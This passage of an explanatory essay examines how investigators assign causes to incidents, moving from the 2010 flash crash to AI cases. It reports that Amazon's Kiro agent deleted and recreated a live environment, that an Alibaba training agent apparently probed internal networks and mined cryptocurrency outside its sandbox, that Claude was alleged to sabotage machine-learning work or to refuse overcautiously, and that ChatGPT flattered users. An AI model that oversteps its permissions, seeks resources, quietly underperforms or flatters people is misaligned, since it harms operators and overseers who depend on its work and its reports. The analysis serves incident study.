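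On 18 May the CFTC and SEC said they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. They had already identified the large seller, whom they did not name, and noted that this trader and others had sold similar amounts before. They then had six working hypotheses, most of which could be true together.

### The large seller

The two agencies' final report, dated 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, put the E-Mini sale at the start of the sequence. The program sold in proportion to volume, which was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The program responded by selling faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000,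 for example, its target would rise from 1,800 contracts a minute to 9,000. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes, a quantity that had once taken the same manager more than five hours to sell.

The report did not name the manager, widely reported to be the investment firm Waddell & Reed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in his statement *Crash Cart*, took the report to mean that "there was no one culprit". FOW's headline shows how quickly coverage of the crash focused on one trade.

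CME Group (2010) objected the next day. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. CME had a commercial interest in defending its market, but nobody has shown these figures to be wrong.

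But share of volume is a weak measure of influence. Suppose an investor sells 100 contracts, and two high-frequency traders then pass them back and forth ten times. Total volume is 1,100 contracts and the investor's share is 9%, even though every contract traded came from that one sale. Net selling is a better measure because it leaves out contracts that traders buy and quickly resell. By the agencies' count, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 14:32 and 14:45, and those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold roughly 35,000 in that time, more than the difference between those two figures.

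The large sale therefore seems to pass the but-for test, but the subtraction assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way without it. Some buyers came in only because prices had dropped, and some other sellers were reacting to the drop. CME's point about the recovery is also persuasive, because the program sold about 40,000 contracts into a rising market, and a sale of this size and speed did no visible harm once buyers had returned.

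The program's small share of sales in the minutes when prices fell fastest is weaker evidence for CME's case, because a trigger can be minor by the time a feedback loop is running, as in the metastable failures of computer systems. The result of the test also depends on which alternative the sale is compared with. The manager had good reason to hedge, and spreading the same sale over five hours might have been enough to avoid the crash.

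### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders would see many apparent sellers and expect the price to fall. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million, and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders.

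The 2010 investigation had concentrated on completed trades, whereas spoof orders are meant to be cancelled before they trade. But CME had noticed Sarao, and on the day of the crash it wrote to remind him that traders must enter orders in good faith. After his arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded the futures market did not cause the crash. This is an odd summary of the regulators' report, whose account of the crash began with a shortage of buyers in that market.

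The CFTC accused Sarao of contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. He had switched off the program at about 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. These facts don't rule him out as a cause, because his orders could have discouraged buyers who then stayed away, and the large seller had also sold on this scale before without a crash. If the market could have survived either one alone but not both, then each was a but-for cause of the crash. If the news from Greece had already driven away enough buyers, the crash would have happened without Sarao.

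Their relative size doesn't settle the question either. Sarao's orders were worth about a twentieth as much as the fund manager's sale, but other traders could see his orders and did not know how much the fund manager still had to sell. Estimating Sarao's effect would require knowing how hundreds of other firms' programs would have reacted to a different set of orders.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea settled what he had done and intended, but no court had to decide whether the crash would have happened without him.

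### The role of high-frequency traders

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used exchange records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade and the side that initiated it. They compared 6 May with the three days before, when nearly 12,000 accounts traded the contract and the 15 they classed as high-frequency traders produced about a third of the volume.

These firms did not change how they traded when prices fell. On 6 May their 16 accounts traded more than 1.4 million contracts, but together they rarely held more than about 3,000. The fund manager wanted to sell 25 times that many. The market looked busy, but its most active traders could take on very little risk. This hidden weakness did no harm as long as ordinary buying and selling roughly balanced.

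An earlier version of the research concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, although their response to the selling made prices more volatile. Behaviour that is harmless on most days can still be a necessary part of a disaster, so the finding that they behaved as usual does not clear them, though it is sometimes read that way. The data also cover only the E-Mini, so they cannot explain why Accenture's shares sold for a cent. Explaining that requires looking at the stub quotes and the firms that stopped trading because they doubted their data.

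### VPIN, a proposed early warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (November 2010) that trouble had been building for hours or even days before the crash. Their evidence was a measure they had devised, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, or VPIN. Market makers earn a small margin when buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. If nearly everyone wants to sell, perhaps because they know something the market makers don't, the market makers are left holding assets that are losing value and may stop trading. Easley and colleagues call such one-sided trading "toxic".

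To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into successive "buckets" of equal volume *V*, typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading. The next step is to estimate how much of each bucket came from buyers (*B*) and how much from sellers (*S*). Every trade has both, so the question is which side was keener to trade, and VPIN infers this from price movements. In the original version, a minute in which the price rose counted entirely as buying. A later version divided each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last *n* buckets, usually 50, as a share of volume:

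VPIN = (|*B*₁ − *S*₁| + |*B*₂ − *S*₂| + … + |*B*ₙ − *S*ₙ|) / (*n* × *V*)

If three buckets of 1,000 contracts each split 500 to 500, 700 to 300 and 100 to 900, the imbalances are 0, 400 and 800, and VPIN is 1,200/3,000, or 0.4. VPIN ranges from 0 for perfectly balanced trading to 1 for completely one-sided trading. It updates faster on busy days because each bucket covers a fixed volume rather than a fixed time. E-Mini volume on 6 May was more than twice its average over the previous three days.

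Easley and colleagues calculated that VPIN had reached its highest level in the contract's history at 14:30, two minutes before the large sale began. If so, the market was already fragile, and the sale was more a trigger than the underlying cause. López de Prado, who then ran high-frequency futures trading at the investment firm Tudor, told a reporter that VPIN could have given two hours' warning and would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker". Circuit breakers halt trading after a large price move, by which time, he said, the infection is already widespread. His main critics, the economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko, quote these remarks in *VPIN Under Ideal Trade Classification*. But nobody was watching VPIN on 6 May; its inventors calculated the high readings afterwards, as the magazine strategy+business noted.

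Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the measure and got different results. In the journal version (2014), they reported that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and was a poor predictor of short-run volatility. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity.

Such a link can arise in a simple model where each minute of trading is all buying or all selling, decided by a coin toss. On a quiet day, 16 minutes of trading might fill one bucket. Most of the buying and selling cancels out, so the average imbalance is about 0.20. If trading becomes four times as heavy, 4 minutes fill the bucket, less cancels out, and the average rises to about 0.38. VPIN nearly doubles, although no trader in the model has private information. Because volume tends to be high when prices are volatile, VPIN would seem to predict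 volatility while adding nothing to the volume figures exchanges already have.

Easley and colleagues replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012) that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate, an analysis we never performed". In a 2014 rejoinder, they added that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko then repeated the analysis with exact records of which side had initiated each trade, and reported the opposite of the original results. VPIN's defenders do not consider this decisive, because an informed trader can post a price and wait for others to accept it, in which case knowing who initiated the trade reveals little about which side was informed.

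The two sides could disagree even about when VPIN peaked because the timing depends on how the analyst assigns trades to buyers and sellers. The crash also filled many buckets with one-sided trading, so any measure of this kind should peak soon afterwards. The objection about volume is more serious for a warning system, because even a record VPIN at 14:30 would have been useless if a simple count of contracts would have given the same warning.

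### Testing a warning on one crash

Easley and colleagues published VPIN's record on the flash crash six months after it happened, when everyone knew which afternoon mattered. Even a worthless measure has a fair chance of looking good in such a test. Suppose researchers try 20 unrelated measures, each of which is in its alarm range 5% of the time by chance. The probability that at least one is in that range just before the crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. VPIN alone has many versions, because researchers must choose the bucket size, the number of buckets, the way of dividing buying from selling and the level that counts as an alarm. With so many versions available, a flattering one can emerge without anyone cheating.

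The true odds are worse than that figure suggests, because the market was tense from the start of 6 May and almost any measure of stress would have been high by lunchtime. Success on one crash is also weak evidence that a measure will detect the next, even if its inventors fixed it in advance. A measure that detects only one crash in twenty still has a one-in-twenty chance of detecting the only crash in the test.

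A single crash also can't show how often a measure raises false alarms. A measure that raises an alarm on the most extreme 5% of trading days will do so about a dozen times a year, and a crash will almost never follow. An exchange that halted trading each time would soon stop using the measure.

Andersen and Bondarenko argued that nobody should adopt a measure of this kind until it has performed well against suitable benchmarks. That means fixing the formula and alarm level beforehand, running them on data not used in the design, and comparing their hits and false alarms with those from plain volume and recent volatility. It is hard to find enough events to test on, and indicators for AI loss of control have the same problem. Nanex catalogued "mini flash crashes", in which a single share drops by more than 0.8% within a second and a half. There are enough of these for statistics, but a second-long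 fault in one share may have little in common with a market-wide collapse.

Acting on a warning also makes its accuracy harder to judge. If CME had paused trading at 14:30 because VPIN was high, and no crash had followed, nobody could have known whether the pause had prevented one or the market was just having an ordinary bad afternoon.

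## Anthropic's three overlapping faults, 2025: diagnosing several failures at once

The flash crash was a single event with several competing explanations. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic had three separate faults that its users experienced as one apparent decline in the quality of its Claude models. Nothing crashed, and most answers were as good as before. Anthropic took more than five weeks to find the faults and tell them apart. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

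### The three faults

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It aims for equally good answers across all of these, but each kind of chip needs its own software adjustments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators saw this arrangement as a challenge in itself.

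| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Likeliest next word dropped | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

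In the first fault, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and tokens are words or pieces of words. These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic did not explain why.

The other two faults affected how Claude chooses words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

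The last fault sometimes excluded the most likely token. If a model gives one token a 90% chance and the fault excludes it, the model has to choose among tokens that shared the remaining 10%.

Engineers had already seen the top token disappear in December 2024 and had added a workaround. They later traced that problem to a mismatch in precision. Claude computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, tie in 16 bits but not in 32, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens first.

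In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a latent fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The repair triggered this fault, and the shortcut returned completely wrong results in certain configurations.

### How the diagnosis went

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. This was reasonable, because until 25 August only one of the three faults, the routing error, was active, and it affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model. Many of the early complaints may have been unrelated to it.

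On 29 August Anthropic changed its load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers. This unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with such routine maintenance. The change was a contributing cause, because it would have done no harm if the routing had worked.

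About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small fault can reach many people if they send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 44 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual chances were not independent, because routing was "sticky" and a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

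No single explanation fitted these reports. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service encountered the routing fault in at most 0.18% of requests and never saw the stray characters. Someone using Haiku 3.5 directly could have trouble unrelated to routing, and a direct user of Sonnet 4 in the last days of August might have encountered all three faults. An engineer who suspected Google's chips, the long-context servers or one particular model would have found some cases that supported the theory and others that contradicted it.

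Anthropic's public account grew as the investigation went on. It first reported a fault that had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). The models and duration match the stray-character fault. On 9 September, Anthropic announced two more faults in its running incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and said both were resolved. Three days later it added that the second also affected Opus 3 and rolled back the change there, so that fault had still been active when Anthropic called it resolved.

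Users had meanwhile suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving worse answers to save computing power. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand. A Claude Code user who felt vindicated listed "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025). The user was right about the decline, but couldn't tell from symptoms like these whether it was intentional.

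Some of the diagnosis remains uncertain. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and removed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also gave no figures for how many requests the second and third faults affected, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the decline each fault explains.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company answers 1,000 requests an hour, and 10% of the answers normally disappoint the user. Three unrelated faults then appear. Fault A affects 4% of requests, fault B 2% and fault C 3%, with no overlap. An affected answer disappoints the user 60% of the time.

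Disappointing answers rise from 100 an hour to 145. Of these, 24 come from fault A, 12 from fault B and 18 from fault C. The other 91 come from requests that no fault touched. An engineer who reads all the complaints together will find general dissatisfaction, with no single fault causing more than a sixth of it. Individual users can tell even less, because someone who sends 20 requests should expect 2.9 disappointing answers instead of 2.

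Engineers usually test an explanation by undoing the suspected change and seeing whether the trouble stops. That works badly here because removing fault A only brings the total down to 125. More than half of the increase remains, so an engineer may wrongly conclude that A was harmless.

Sorting the answers into groups works better. Suppose fault B occurs only on one type of chip, which handles a tenth of all requests and has neither of the other faults. The fault then affects 20% of the requests on that chip and raises the share of disappointing answers there to 20%, twice the normal rate. But this comparison is possible only if the company recorded which chip produced each answer, and somebody has to think of sorting by chip. With five models, three kinds of chip, three ways of reaching the service and 30 days, there are 1,350 groups to compare. If each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal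 by luck, nearly 70 will look abnormal even if there is no fault. VPIN had the same weakness because it had many possible versions.

### Why tests and monitoring missed the decline

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety tests and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group first. None of this caught the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer with one badly chosen word can still be correct.

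The tests were also too noisy to detect a small fault. On a benchmark of 500 questions, each of which a model has an 80% chance of getting right, luck alone typically moves the score by nearly two points. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if it made every affected answer wrong. At its peak, when it affected 16% of requests, the fault could have lowered the score by up to 13 points, which would have been hard to miss. But a benchmark can detect a routing error only if its questions are routed the same way as users' requests, and Anthropic was not yet testing its live systems continuously.

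As in a gray failure, users had evidence that the company's monitoring didn't capture. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff may read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These rules exist for good reasons, but they kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. The compiler fault was hard to diagnose even with an example, because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

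### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

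The check for stray characters would catch a repeat of one fault. Continuous testing covers many more kinds of failure, but it still depends on whether the tests can detect whatever goes wrong next.

### User complaints as a warning signal

Complaints gave the earliest sign of trouble and helped engineers locate it. Reports about Opus 3, for instance, led them to a model they had not yet repaired. Specific reports were more useful than ones like "Claude got worse", which could have many causes. A Thai word in an English answer suggests a fault in the step where the model selects tokens.

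Complaints are hard to interpret because people complain about AI models all the time. In one week of August 2026, users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all complained that their models had become wordier and less reliable, according to *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI. Once people hear of a decline, they also notice bad answers they would earlier have ignored, so complaints can jump when the fault is small or when there is none.

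Users seldom know whether their problems are connected. *GPT-5.6 High/Very High now feels like performative reasoning rather than deep reasoning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, lists shallow reasoning, inaccessible files and repeated review delays, then adds, "I cannot say whether these issues share a cause." An ordinary outage is much easier to diagnose. When ChatGPT and other services failed on 25 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) dated two disruptions to the minute and traced both to one incompatible configuration update.

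Complaints also reveal only faults that people dislike. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, partly because it had trained the model on their feedback. FXStreet (2025) reported that the company acknowledged such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some users complained about the flattery, but others had been rewarding it. An AI system that did harm while pleasing its users might draw very few complaints.

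### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

The next case came within weeks. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported a decline in quality from mid-September 2025, although the company's main measurements showed nothing wrong. OpenAI made all its staff use the same version as customers, and began linking each complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that there was no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and answers deteriorated in long sessions that the software had repeatedly summarised. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

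An investigation that has found several real causes can seem complete when it isn't. OpenAI's investigation missed a fault in the Codex release of 1 October 2025 that changed the settings passed to other programs, which could slow them down without any error message. According to the timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer Fitch, the fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. Fitch reported it, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026.

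Anthropic had a close repeat in the spring of 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, the company traced complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes, whose combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation":

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, to reduce long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
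- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed this on 20 April.

The first of these was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had announced in the product, so "fault" describes it poorly. The second made Claude forgetful and also made users run through their usage allowances too fast, probably because the software had to keep reprocessing text it would normally have stored. These two complaints seemed unrelated, although the several causes together looked like a single problem.

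Anthropic again failed at first to reproduce the decline in its tests. Weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the instruction about length, until a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. Two unrelated experiments also kept staff from seeing the reasoning bug. The 2025 remedies did not prevent a recurrence, but they had addressed a different part of the system. This time Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers and the model itself were working properly, which narrowed the search. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

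The complaints lagged behind the faults. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared on 14 April, four days after the second fix and two days before the third change, when none of the three faults was active in an up-to-date copy. People were describing the previous weeks, and some had probably not installed the update. A company that watched only the volume of complaints could have concluded that its fixes had failed.

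Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) records that OpenAI opened an incident in May 2026 after reports that its GPT-5.5 model was "performing worse for some users", and applied a remedy about eight hours later. The timeline gives no cause. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a less reliable source, says OpenAI's Codex lead blamed two bugs. If so, faults had overlapped again, but OpenAI separated them much faster than Anthropic had.

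### Faults, hidden policies and alleged sabotage

The investigators in all these cases assumed that nobody had made the answers worse on purpose, but that assumption failed in June 2026. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that for the first two days after releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic restricted some AI research with safeguards that users could not see. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the policy or a bug had caused it. Critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company, according to Fortune (2026), and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the measure "secret sabotage". Anthropic removed the hidden safeguards.

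That history made a new accusation more believable in November 2026, when users alleged that Claude was deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. One developer compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Anthropic's Edwin Wee Arbus replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and sometimes makes mistakes (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026). The company attributed some of the reports to the model being too cautious (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026).

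One pair of training runs can't show whether the subject affected Claude's work, because two attempts by the same model may also differ widely. A statement about training doesn't rule out that a model has learned to do worse work on certain subjects without anyone intending it. Investigators could run a better test by giving Claude the same task many times, describing it as AI research in half the trials and as something else in the rest, and comparing the results. A consistent gap would show that the subject mattered, but investigators would still need to determine whether caution, a hidden rule or something like sabotage caused it.

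## Amazon and Alibaba, 2025: deciding whether an AI agent was the cause

An AI agent with permission to change live systems can cause an outage directly. In December 2025, a tool in Amazon's cloud service stopped working after engineers let a coding agent make changes. The company and some of its employees later disagreed publicly about whether this was an AI failure, though they largely agree on how it happened. Also that December, a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described security alerts that it had first treated as an ordinary breach and then traced to an agent in training. How those alerts came about is still in doubt.

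### The Kiro outage

The Amazon case became public on 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let its Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, GeekWire reported. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources also said the AI tools had the same permissions as staff and did not need the usual approval.

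Amazon responded with an unusually sharp public statement that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual change. The outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the region was in mainland China. Amazon still added several safeguards, including a rule that a second person must review access to live systems.

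The statement did not address whether Kiro had deleted the environment. AWS confirmed a few days later that it had, according to the column *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026). AWS told the columnist that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. A spokesperson said that Kiro works with its user's permissions, and that the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had".

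AWS would not disclose Kiro's request or the engineer's reply. The columnist guessed that the request was vague, perhaps an offer to tidy up the environment, since few engineers would knowingly agree to delete a live one. This is plausible, but no published evidence supports it.

The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. Employees had told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in two recent disruptions, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that the second event affected AWS.

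### "User error, not AI error"

At least two factors pass the but-for test. Cost Explorer would have kept running if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair, or if the role had not allowed the deletion. The engineer was probably a but-for cause too, since someone who knew how much power the agent had might have checked its plan, but this depends on the undisclosed exchange. The lack of a second reviewer may be a fourth cause.

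The employees' description and Amazon's can therefore both be true. The employees pointed to the trigger, Kiro's decision to delete, and Amazon to a latent fault, the excessive permissions, which had been harmless until then. Amazon's focus on permissions makes practical sense, because narrower permissions and a second reviewer protect against careless people as well as careless agents. But "user error", even if accurate, does not justify Amazon's stronger claim that the cause was "not AI".

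Amazon supported the stronger claim by arguing that a person could have made the same mistake, but the but-for test depends on whether a person doing this repair would have made it. In a hypothetical example, engineers with the over-broad role wrongly delete the environment once in 1,000 manual repairs, while an agent with the same role does so ten times in 1,000. Amazon's description fits all eleven outages, because each required the bad permissions. Yet about nine of the agent's ten outages would not have happened if people had done the work. If the agent's rate were also one in 1,000, Amazon would have a good case that the choice of tool made no difference. Amazon has published no such comparison, and it has an interest in the answer because it sells AI agents to its cloud customers.

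A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

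Amazon still said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. This explains why the outage was large but not why it began. If the engineer would have acted differently without the tool's bad advice, the tool was a contributing cause, and so was whoever had left the wiki out of date.

The choice of label also affects the statistics. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, counts the Kiro outage as an AI incident and describes the agent's actions as central. The entry attributes at least two outages to AWS, which Amazon denies, and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them. An estimate of the base rate of harmful agent behaviour from such records would be much higher if it counted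 every outage in which an agent took part than if it accepted each company's own verdict.

### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

The Alibaba team was training ROME, a model designed to work as an agent. The training was partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and behaviour that earns a high score is strengthened. Each attempt is called an episode. A short passage of *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's long technical paper mostly about its training software, describes what happened.

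Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. Training measurements had shown no earlier sign of trouble. The team suspected that someone had misconfigured the rules for outgoing traffic or that an outsider had broken in. These were sensible first guesses, since both happen far more often than an agent misusing its own training servers.

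The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and the records of each training episode. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers read the model's logs for those episodes and found that the agent had itself started the steps that produced the traffic. These steps were not in the task instructions, and the tasks did not require them.

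Attribution took two stages. The timestamps narrowed the search to certain episodes, and the logs then connected the traffic to the agent's own commands. Both records were needed. The firewall could identify the servers but not what was running on them, and the training logs contained so much activity that nobody had a reason to single out those episodes before the alerts.

### Doubts about the Alibaba account

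A match in time is weak evidence if it could easily arise by chance. If a single agent runs code for a tenth of the time, the chance that five unrelated alerts all fall within those periods is 1 in 100,000. But training runs many episodes in parallel. With 50 agents working independently, at least one will be running code about 99.5% of the time, and five unrelated alerts will all match some agent's activity about 97% of the time. The Alibaba team's system can run tens of thousands of environments at once. A match is informative only if it links each alert to one particular episode, preferably on the same machine. The team wrote that it had found specific episodes, but didn't report how many alerts there were or how much activity was under way at the time.

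Even a perfect match cannot distinguish the agent's own actions from those of software it installed. A commenter on sfv's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that the agent might have downloaded a malicious package, which is ready-made code with an attack hidden inside. The traffic would then begin during the agent's episodes, and the agent's command to install the package would appear in the logs. The commenter also pointed out that one of the reported actions would be very useful to an outside attacker but nearly useless to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud.

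The team says the agent started the relevant steps, which counts against this theory, but the passage describes the logs without quoting them. Outsiders could judge better if they could see the commands or knew who would have received the mined currency, since an attacker's code would normally send the proceeds to the attacker.

It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which would suggest it was ROME. But the passage appears in a section on preparing training data, and begins by describing how the team generated example attempts at tasks. The team used other, stronger models to produce many of those examples, so one of them may have been responsible instead.

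A later statement on X, attributed to Alibaba's side, made the paper's account harder to assess. According to the statement, a model auditing a server's security had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate, monitoring caught it immediately, and everything stayed inside a strictly isolated sandbox. The paper had described behaviour outside the intended sandbox that recurred over several runs and that the team at first misread. The two accounts may describe different episodes. If they describe the same one, at least one is wrong on an important point, because a simulation that stays in its sandbox is a much smaller problem than an agent using the company's computers for its own ends.

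The agent's motive is the least certain part of the incident. The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. Some readers took this to mean that the agent acted to get money or computing power for its task, but the phrase could also describe unplanned actions that training had happened to reinforce. The distinction made little difference to what the security team had to do that morning. It matters more for prediction, because an agent that seeks resources for many different tasks is likely to do so again in new settings.

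The team's first theory, misconfigured controls, may also have been partly right. Its paper describes sandboxes with individual limits on network access, yet the traffic reached the company's firewall, so those limits were missing, too loose or ineffective. At Alibaba, as at Amazon, misconfigured controls and the agent's actions may both have been causes.

The warning was slow to reach people outside the company. The team first published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Wide news coverage began only in March, with reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The passage was public in the meantime, but it was only a few paragraphs in a paper whose title and summary did not mention a security incident.

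### What the law counts as an AI incident

Legislators have to decide how certain a company must be about the cause before it has to report. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

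The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If an AI tool misread a scan and a doctor chose the wrong treatment as a result, the case would presumably qualify, even though the doctor made the decision. By the same reasoning, if the harm at Amazon had been serious enough, the company could not have excluded its AI tool's bad advice merely because an engineer had acted on it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between it and the system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the test is likewise whether the malfunction was causal "or likely to be causal" for the harm. Providers can send an incomplete report before they have a full diagnosis and finish it later. They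 must also notify the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, since attempts to fix a fault can destroy the evidence of what caused it.

Article 55 separately requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

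California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
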